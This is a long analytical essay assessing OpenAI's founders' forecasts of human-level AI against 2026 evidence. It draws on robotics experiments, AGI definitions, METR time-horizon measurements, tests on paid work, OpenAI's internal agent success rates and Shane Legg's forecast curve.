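Of Brockman's other tasks, AI has advanced furthest on those done entirely on a computer. He asked only that AI help to design software, and it clearly does. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, gave language models four hours and a graphics chip to train controllers for simulated robots. The models chose the rewards, the practice environment and the network design, and the newest models generally trained the best controllers. This is a small example of AI devising and performing experiments, though in robotics software rather than chemistry or neuroscience.

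Laboratory work and surgery also need hands. A language model can suggest an experiment, but a person or machine has to carry it out. Operating better than a surgeon looks like the hardest item on Brockman's list, because it requires more dexterity than loading a dishwasher and mistakes are far more serious.

### Inside the model or around it

Developers can remove a limit by training the model until it has the ability itself, or by leaving the model unchanged and adding tools, notes or a separate controller to make up for what it lacks. Removing these additions shows which method they used. A chatbot can still translate without its notes, but a robot that depends on a separate controller for balance will fall over without it.

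Berman and colleagues asked language models with no special robotics training to carry out simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, by giving a robot arm each movement command. The best model succeeded 5.5% of the time, and several never succeeded. The models were also far too slow to control legged robots in real time, which requires about 83 commands a second. They managed one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked.

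The models did much better when they could supervise a pre-trained controller that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. But most of that skill came from the controller, which usually did better without a supervisor. Older models ruined most of its work by interfering. Newer ones were better at predicting when it was about to fail, and the strongest helped it with some tasks it could not do alone.

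Sometimes the obstacle is the software that connects a model to its tools. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the typical attempt took 16.6 minutes. New control software let it send several commands without stopping for another response each time. It then succeeded in all 10 attempts, in about 4 minutes each, at less than a tenth of the cost. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same, so the first results had made it look more limited than it was.

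### Learning after training

Of the items on Sutskever's list, lifetime learning has changed least. Developers normally stop adjusting a language model's connections when they release it. If the model then works out something useful, the result is stored only in the text it is working from, and is lost when that text is discarded.

OpenAI's robot hand already adapted in a similar way in 2019. In simulation, each flip of the cube took less time than the last as the network adjusted to the conditions. When the researchers wiped its memory, it slowed down and had to adapt again. The network had learned in training how to adjust during a run, but the run did not change its weights.

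Saved notes can make this kind of learning last longer. Laurente-Ticong describes a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practiced a task five times, saved instructions for itself, and then tried the task in unfamiliar rooms.

All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none of them got a single item of laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. One reason may be that notes suit some skills better than others. A model can write down "turn left after the shelves", but it is much harder to describe how to grip a wet plate. (Controlling fingers by writing code is also awkward, which may explain just as much.)

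The developer can instead retrain the model on what it has done. 1X does this with its robot NEO, using sessions in which an employee steers the robot to improve the model that controls it. The robots may improve, but only because the company collects the data and retrains the model. Learning from experience only through retraining would be a serious handicap in a human employee, although many employers might accept it if the retraining were frequent and every employee benefited from it.

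### Few examples and long tasks

Language models have become much better at learning from a few attempts. Berman and colleagues tested several generations of models on simple control problems, including a pinball game they invented so that no model could have seen it before. Older and newer models did about equally well on their first attempts at most problems, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts.

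Robots are well behind. Rivière and Denain found no evidence that a robot able to make some dishes could learn a similar one from fewer than ten demonstrations, as a person easily would. SkildAI claims to have taught a robot to water plants with less than an hour of demonstrations, but has released very little footage.

Long tasks are difficult because small failure rates compound. If a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A system that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better if the mistakes are reversible. In a separate Artificial Analysis experiment with a breakable dish, seven models broke it at least once, although they had the information that it was fragile.

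A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, which shows that machines can work reliably for a long time. But this was one short task repeated many times, and a badly folded napkin did not affect the next one. Berman and colleagues found that models still failed when each step depended on remembering earlier ones, for example when they had to find their way back through a space after the markers had gone.

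Here too the trend is upward but uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at finding its way back, but its score for getting past invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. The Artificial Analysis results are more encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

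### One change of method or many

The biggest advances came from a single change, pre-training on text. It removed the need for labels and for a separate model for each language task, made language tasks feasible, and let models learn some tasks from a few examples. With vehicles, researchers removed the limits roughly one at a time. If they had removed the other limits that way too, the founders could point to a long run of separate successes, each a small reason to expect another. The planned route through games and robots produced a Dota champion and a skilful robot hand, but no general system.

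That route was still useful. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman counts an early Dota result among the foundations of the company's progress because it took reinforcement learning to a new scale. He also lists the sentiment neuron and the work on human feedback, but not robotics. Reinforcement learning later became central to improving language models after pre-training.

This history only partly supports the founders' reasoning. They correctly forecast that constraints would fall, but one large success is a weaker basis for extrapolation than many small ones, since nobody can assume that another method as productive as pre-training will be found. However, problems that Sutskever listed separately turned out to share much of their solution. This counts against critics such as Bakshi, who argue that progress on one requirement of general intelligence is not progress on the others. It also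 means that the number of remaining limits is a poor guide to how far away human-level AI is.

The founders expected progress on any of their projects to help the rest, and they were partly right. Language models have helped with games and are beginning to help with robots. The systems trained on games and robots contributed techniques to language models but very little knowledge.

The main obstacle to automating physical work now seems to be largely a shortage of data. People had already written the text that language models learned from, but nobody had recorded human hands at work on a similar scale, and companies are now paying to do so. If Figure's result holds up and extends to chores its robots have never practised, the founders' gradual path would look much more plausible for physical tasks too. Lifetime learning is a different problem, because more data before release does not help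 a model keep learning afterwards. Either notes and frequent retraining will be good enough for most work, or researchers will need one of the new ideas that Sutskever thought were missing in 2016.

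## Whether AI now performs at human level on virtually every intellectual task

OpenAI's founders and their critics disagreed about whether AI was on a path to human level, but both treated human level as the milestone to watch for. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because there is no reason for AI to stop improving at human level, and it need not reach that level in every subject at once.

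### Why human level may be the wrong milestone

Goertzel said that "the human level is an arbitrary point" in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 Scientific American article. He and other early AGI researchers expected machines to pass human level and keep improving, because they saw no reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that how intelligent a system is and how general it is are separate questions. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models could attempt almost any task in words, though they did many of them badly. He thinks AGI arrived with these models. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued this in a 2023 essay, citing language models' ability to do things nobody had directly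 trained them to do.

One objection is that language is only one of several human abilities. Musser notes that people who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different, because nobody can cleanly separate their language ability from their reasoning. A model can also use other programs for tasks it does badly.

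He is right that general systems came early. But the founders had also forecast how well AI would do its tasks, and GPT-3 got most four-digit additions wrong. By his definition AGI arrived years ago, but whether AI can match people is still an open question.

In 2023 a Google DeepMind group that included Legg combined both dimensions in a scale called *Levels of AGI*. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately, from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, up to "superhuman". The group rated the ChatGPT of the time as emerging general AI, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as superhuman narrow AI.

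A single rating cannot show how uneven a system's abilities are. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, a term that Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. Her example is an early Anthropic experiment in which a model ran a small shop. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost, and it sometimes made up its payment address, so customers' money could not reach it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. If abilities are this uneven, a model might translate better than most people for years before it can keep a shop solvent, and AI would not reach human level on any particular day in between.

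*From AGI to ASI*, a later report by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), goes further. It places machine intelligence on a continuum that runs past human level to superintelligence and, at its upper end, to an ideal agent that exists only in theory. Legg and Hutter, who contributed to the report, had already ranked agents on such a scale with their 2007 formula. If progress keeps accelerating, which the researchers say nobody can rule out, they think there might be a series of changes across many areas of science and technology rather than one great change when human-level AI appears.

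Their cost estimates give another reason to expect this. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford what only the richest companies can afford today, even if no model became more intelligent. An ability's effect on the world therefore depends on its price as well as its level, and a milestone defined by level alone does not account for price.

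### Why the forecast still needs a threshold

These are good reasons not to expect everything to change on a single day, but weaker reasons to give up the threshold, because without one nobody could find out whether the founders were right. Most countries treat people as adults from 18. The number is arbitrary and nobody matures overnight, but courts need some number to decide who can sign a contract. Genewein and colleagues also need the term "human-level AGI", since they use it to mark where their subject begins.

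Human level is also less arbitrary than Goertzel suggests. For any one task, it is roughly the point at which an employer could use a machine instead of a person and get an equally good result, which matters a great deal to employers. Machines will reach this point at different times for different tasks, so a test of the founders' forecast has to count how many tasks are past it. "Virtually every" requires a high count but allows a few exceptions.

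Applying the test requires deciding which tasks to include, which people to compare the AI with, what counts as success and how much help the AI may have. The founding statement left all of this open, and the choice of people probably matters most. A 2026 model would beat a randomly chosen adult at most questions about law or chemistry, because most adults know little about either. It has a much harder time against lawyers on law and chemists on chemistry. No individual could beat the specialists in every subject, but comparing AI with specialists is more useful for the forecast, since an employer choosing between a machine and a person would normally consider a person trained for the job.

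### The claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that AI already had human-level general intelligence. Their main reason was that people demanded more of machines than of each other. We call a person generally intelligent without expecting perfection or mastery of every field, and the four academics thought language models had shown enough range and depth to meet the same standard.

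This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it does not show whether the founders' forecast has come true. Almost every adult is generally intelligent in this sense, but very few, if any, could do the work of a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a translator. A machine could also be generally intelligent and still be worse than trained people at many intellectual tasks.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, then told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, explains that Huang had a modest standard in mind, under which an AI agent would only have to create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

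Brockman was more careful that spring. He told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", and that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and said it would still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This description was useful because people could check it and it covered the weakest abilities as well as the strongest.

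Five months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He thought people looking back in a few years would place the creation of AGI at about this time. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, his reason was that the same models could solve mathematical problems open for 100 years, speed up the economy and help people in their personal lives.

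That is evidence of very strong performance on some tasks and of a wide range of abilities. It does not address the floor that Brockman had described in April, and he did not offer a test of it in September. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI achieved, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not claim in its launch materials to have achieved AGI. A few days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best.

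The Swiss newspaper Blick objected in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* that nobody can refute a claim of AGI as long as AGI is a feeling, and noted that most of the performance figures at the launch came from OpenAI. Siegler (2026) was harsher in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, calling AGI a marketing term and saying Brockman was using it as one. This vagueness is a change from 2015, when the founders forecast something demanding and refused to say when it would arrive. Brockman gave a date but was vague about what had happened then.

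### The reasons for denying it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised deep learning for many years, thinks language models are "deeply flawed imitators". In an October 2025 talk that Buntz describes, he said they often go wrong on things unlike those they were trained on, a problem he first wrote about in 1998. He mentioned models that could not label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and produced wiring diagrams that might kill anyone who followed them. He also argued that making models larger was no longer working, citing GPT-5, released that August, which he called "just okay".

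The claim about scaling looks weaker now, because combined scores across many benchmarks have kept rising since GPT-5 came out. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal index rose at 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, so the difference does not prove an acceleration, but neither shows a slowdown. Astra's results on the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games also count against a strong version of Marcus's complaint about new situations. In April, Brockman accepted the milder version, that models still fail at odd moments on easy tasks.

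Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole Internet or use so much computing power on a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. This standard is higher than human level because it requires a machine to learn better than people do from less material. Like Chollet's, it concerns how a machine learns, so Bach could be right about intelligence even if AI fulfils the forecast.

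Goertzel has used Astra, and told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster. He meant this partly as criticism, since he thinks the system lacks a creative spark. Yet a machine that can do an experienced researcher's work in less time would satisfy the founding statement for the tasks he gave it. His objection applies only to tasks that require new ideas, and AI has done worst on these in recent tests.

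### A score for general ability

One way to test the claims is to score each part of intelligence separately. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which requires AGI to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, visual processing, speed and long-term memory, and weights them equally. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

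The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which fits the lack of progress on lifetime learning. A model with full marks for everything else and zero for this would score 90%. Anyone who saw only the total might think it was nearly at human level, but in a job it would start each day with no memory of the day before.

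An employer might not weight the ten abilities equally. Notes and retraining can also make up for some of the missing memory. But the design has an advantage over most tests because the abilities come from research on people, so developers did not pick them to suit their models. Both scores are for models that companies have since replaced several times.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers collected tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people doing them. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and worked out how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and reads off the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's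 time horizon.

Suppose a model completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of three-day tasks, where the lengths are how long people take. Its time horizon is four hours, however long the model takes. It fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can replace a person for four hours. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of METR's tasks, which was to write software that processes payments in different currencies and time zones without charging anyone twice. People took almost 24 hours on average, so a model with a 24-hour horizon would have roughly an even chance of finishing it.

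This measure let METR put very different models on one chart, which ordinary tests do not allow because models soon get nearly everything right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined tasks that take a few seconds with research problems that take experts eight hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model behind the original ChatGPT could manage tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds, while GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

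By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones they had. With the margin of error, METR's estimate for the model ranged from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR.

METR therefore added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The title of the paper it published on 20 November 2026 states both findings: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has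 been doubling every 3.6 months.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that METR's employees found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already included rated arguments among the five tasks it used in September to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to its summary (METR, 2026).

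The gap probably exists in part because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a new research direction is good, and finding out may take years. Such tasks make up a large part of what judges, editors and scientists do, and the founding statement did not exclude them. Even two examples are strong evidence against a claim about virtually every task, because a person can do both.

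Even the tasks AI completed are weaker evidence about real work than the chart suggests. Witkin lists ways in which METR's original tasks differed from real ones, as METR acknowledged: computers could score all of them automatically, none involved other agents, and few penalized mistakes. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. If a different group of programmers had taken half as long, every horizon would be half as long.

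METR has also compared the cost of AI and human work, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as they can. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the main contributors and estimated that people spend about 16 hours, worth some $2,500, on each 1% improvement. METR then had six AI models work on the same problem. AI was cheaper than people only for small improvements, and the spending level above which a human became the better buy ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Astra was not among the six models, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

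### Tests on paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a direct test would use tasks that people are paid to do. OpenAI published such a test, GDPval, in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations contributed tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in slightly less than half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had reached about 71% on the same measure.

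A month after GDPval appeared, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, and its results looked very different from GDPval's. The researchers took 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and video. They gave AI agents the same brief and files, then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects.

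Companies have released much stronger models since, so neither figure describes AI now. But the two tests came out so close together that the contrast is still useful: AI was close to professionals at pieces of work but far from them at whole projects. GDPval's tasks were fairly short, and the model received the material it needed. A freelance project took a person many hours and needed several kinds of skill, and a client will reject an animation whose sound doesn't play even if the pictures are excellent.

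Astra's results from September 2026 fall in the same way, although the tests are different. Business Standard reports 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. Astra needed about 40 minutes for each of the computer tasks, compared with 75 for its predecessor. Without office workers' success rates on the same tests, these percentages cannot show whether Astra is above or below human level. Blick noted that the launch also included no single GDPval result that would settle the matter.

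### OpenAI's record of its own work

The most detailed evidence from real work comes from inside OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026 as an update of a September report, estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

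The rates vary widely by type of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI's summary, and the other two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
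| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference software runs a finished model for its users. It has to be fast and reliable for millions of people at once, so an error is serious. Monitoring a training run mostly means watching measurements and reporting anything strange, and a program has an advantage there because people get bored.

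These rates come from actual assignments, which makes them more realistic than a test, but researchers chose what to assign. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what people delegate. The figures exclude work that people keep for themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the September report, says that agents rarely did high-level planning. An average over delegated tasks can therefore rise to 100% while people still do the hardest part of the job.

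The figures are also well below what one would expect from METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside two companies. He got about nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, where he adjusted in the agents' favour for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests and a general capability index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI.

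Part of this gap comes from how METR measured the length of tasks. It timed skilled people who did not know the particular problem, and a specialist who does know it may be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as five hours in METR's test might therefore count as half an hour inside OpenAI. Even after a tenfold correction, a threefold or fourfold gap remains, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

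OpenAI's researchers value the agents far more than these rates might suggest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 would choose the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. In a separate survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

The speed and number of agents probably explain this. In October a typical researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, and more than two thirds had at least four agents working at once at busy times. If four agents try a task and one succeeds, the researcher still has the result, provided it is easy to recognise. An agent can therefore be worth more than a colleague even if it is less capable. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices.

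According to iXBT, the researchers still believe they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. The researchers who worked on pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers are hardly neutral about their own importance, and one of them had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last. But their account agrees with METR's results on open-ended tasks.

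### The same figures under two standards

In OpenAI's table, the agent's success rate is highest for monitoring and lowest for writing inference software. OpenAI doesn't say how often a good engineer would succeed at these tasks, but with an invented figure of 75% for both, the agent would be slightly better than the engineer at monitoring and much worse at writing inference software.

Suppose a team delegates 100 tasks to the agent, 90 in monitoring and 10 in inference software. On average, the agent would complete about 71 of the monitoring tasks and two or three of the inference tasks. Its completion rate would be 73.6%, almost the same as the engineer's. If the team split the tasks equally between the two kinds, the rate would drop to 52%, although the agent had not changed. OpenAI's warning about delegation matters because a team could raise the agent's average by 20 points just by assigning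 it more of the tasks it already does well.

Under the founding statement, the AI has to match people at virtually every task, so neither average counts. Each kind of task needs its own comparison, and the agent fails one of the two. More monitoring cannot make up for that. At the same 75% standard, it would also fail four of the five kinds of task in the table, though only narrowly on technical questions.

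The Charter's definition can lead to a different answer because it requires an agent to outperform people at only "most" of the valuable work. The answer therefore depends on what people pay for each kind of work. If the company pays $60,000 a year for monitoring and $40,000 for inference software, an agent that outperforms people at monitoring outperforms them at most of the work by value, however badly it does the rest. If the company pays $20,000 for monitoring and $80,000 for inference software, which seems more realistic given how scarce good engineers are, the same agent does not.

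A whole project is even harder. Suppose an agent must launch a training run, monitor it and write the software to serve the finished model. If success at each stage were independent, the agent would complete all three without help about 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25). This is one way AI can do well on separate tasks but badly on freelance projects.

The economy also includes far more than software research. Under the Charter, AI would have to outperform people at a majority of valuable work, including the manual work that robots still do poorly, and nobody has measured anything close to that. The founding statement covers only intellectual tasks, but nearly all of them. On the evidence of November 2026, AI has not met that standard. Models do worse than people at judging arguments, have not designed a test that METR's researchers would use, and complete on their own slightly less than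 half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Brockman's claim is more defensible for well-specified computer tasks with checkable results, where the best models now equal or beat trained people at much of the work.

AI may have large effects before it can do the remaining tasks at human level. Infobae reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal work and estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it, so AI's share is uncertain. If METR is even roughly right, AI that still falls short of human level in judgement has already made AI improve much faster, as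 the researchers who distrust the milestone would expect.

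## How the founders' forecasts and the experts' forecasts have held up

In 2015, OpenAI's founders gave no date for human-level AI, so their forecast can't be checked against one. Other forecasts were more specific. Shane Legg of DeepMind published a probability curve for when human-level AI would arrive, Sutskever sent Musk a list of predictions with deadlines, and hundreds of AI researchers have given dates in surveys. Some of those dates have now passed.

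### Scoring a forecast that has no date

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, recommend turning a vague forecast into a claim that somebody could check, without making it stronger or weaker than the forecaster intended. Three of the four claims in the founding statement are about AI itself, and this method works on all three.

The claim that researchers would keep removing constraints could have proved wrong by now. AI had stalled before, and Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that after about 1973 few experts even discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. If AI had stalled again, image classifiers would have improved a little each year while every problem on Sutskever's 2016 list remained unsolved. Instead, researchers largely solved language and partly solved transfer. The founders deserve some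 credit for their forecast, because the White House committee of 2016 was much less hopeful about expanding narrow systems.

The claim about the endpoint had no deadline and could not have failed in eleven years, so it earns no credit for having survived.

The founders' refusal to give a date has implications that people can check, even though it looks like the safest thing they did. If the arrival of human-level AI is hard to predict, people who do give dates should disagree widely, and experts should forecast badly. If the surveys had settled on one year and the milestones had arrived on schedule, the founders would have been wrong that it was hard to predict.

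A forecast that states a probability can be scored exactly. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, while someone who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. The founders gave no probability, so their forecast cannot be scored this way.

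### Legg's probability curve

Legg made his forecast before DeepMind existed. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made it more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had just read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) put the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" at 2025 and the expected year at 2028, and was 90% sure that it would come between 2018 and 2036. On 31 December 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, describing it as a log-normal distribution and assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

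A log-normal curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls away slowly. It suits waiting times, because the event cannot happen before the starting date but may take very long. Two numbers, μ and σ, fix its shape. In years after the starting date:

- the mode, or most likely time, is exp(μ − σ²)
- the median, by which the chance reaches 50%, is exp(μ)
- the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2).

Legg did not state a starting date, so this calculation assumes the beginning of 2012, the day after he wrote. The mode is then 13 years and the mean is 16 years. Dividing the mean by the mode gives exp(3σ²/2) = 16/13, so σ² is about 0.138 and σ is about 0.37. The median is 16 × exp(−0.069), or 14.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026. The chance of human-level AI before the start of 2028 is the area under the standard normal curve below σ/2, or 57%. Starting in 2009, 2010 or 2011 hardly changes the median date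 or the probability.

The curve also roughly fits the interval he had given in 2009, if he meant the shortest range that contains 90% of the probability. If the curve starts at the beginning of 2010, that range runs from early 2018 to mid-2037. Cutting 5% off each end instead would give 2019 to 2040.

People usually summarise Legg's forecast as a 50% chance by 2028. This simplifies his curve, but he gave that figure himself in a 2011 interview, as TIME notes. In the same interview he gave 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050. His curve reaches 90% in 2036, 14 years earlier. He made both forecasts within one year, so the second decimal place of any figure calculated from them means very little.

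Legg's curve gives almost exactly even odds that human-level AI will exist by the end of 2026, so its absence then would not show that his forecast was wrong. Its absence at the end of 2036 would count against the forecast, because the curve gives that outcome only about an 8% chance.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the 2009 post, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of such a narrow interval when people with similar knowledge, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg said he hoped Tenenbaum was right. He replied that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect.

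Shulman had a good point, since even people who attended a conference on AGI that year expected a longer wait. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that their median date for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation, was 2040.

Legg's reasons have held up less well than his dates. He predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and it reached a little under half that, which is close for an eleven-year forecast. But he concluded that computing power would probably no longer hold AGI back, and that the main problem was finding the right algorithms. Developers have since made much of their progress by training similar networks with far more computing power. He also expected that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. Critics did reject Brockman's claim in September 2026, but they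 would have done so whether or not the claim was true.

### The proto-AGI due in 2019

In December 2011 Legg also said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with several basic abilities, nearly all of them learned.

| Legg's criterion | End of 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision and sound processing | Yes, in separate networks | Yes |
| Basic language | Yes, in GPT-2 | Yes |
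| Basic control of movement | Yes, in OpenAI's robot hand | Yes, but clumsy |
| Solving simple problems, including new ones | Barely | Yes |
| All of these in one system | No | Close to it, or yes |

His prediction had not come true by the deadline, because researchers had the parts in 2019 but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, but it did not process sound. The leading models now go well beyond the problem-solving he described, and GPT-6 Astra can also control robot arms.

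The proto-AGI thus took at least eleven years instead of eight. If the rest of his schedule slipped in the same proportion, the median for human-level AI would move from 2026 to about 2032. This calculation is crude because it relies on one milestone, but that milestone is the only part of his forecast whose date has passed.

When asked in the 2011 interview what achievement would put human-level AI within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are the nearest thing to this so far, but the games are small and nobody has shown that learning one helped Astra with the next. If those results count anyway, Legg's answer implies human-level AI by September 2031.

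### Whether "minimal AGI" is the same target

In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He said AI was not there yet and guessed it would take about two more years, though it might take one or five. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* adds that he expected full AGI three to six years later. Full AGI would be able to do everything the most gifted people can do, such as inventing a new theory in physics.

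He also proposed a two-stage test. In the first stage, the AI attempts thousands of tasks for which researchers know how well people typically do, and one failure is enough to rule it out. In the second, a team spends a month or two looking for any ordinary mental task it fails, and may inspect its inner workings. If the team finds nothing, Legg would call the system minimal AGI. He mentioned some tasks that AI would have failed in 2025, such as learning a job over time, or judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is further away.

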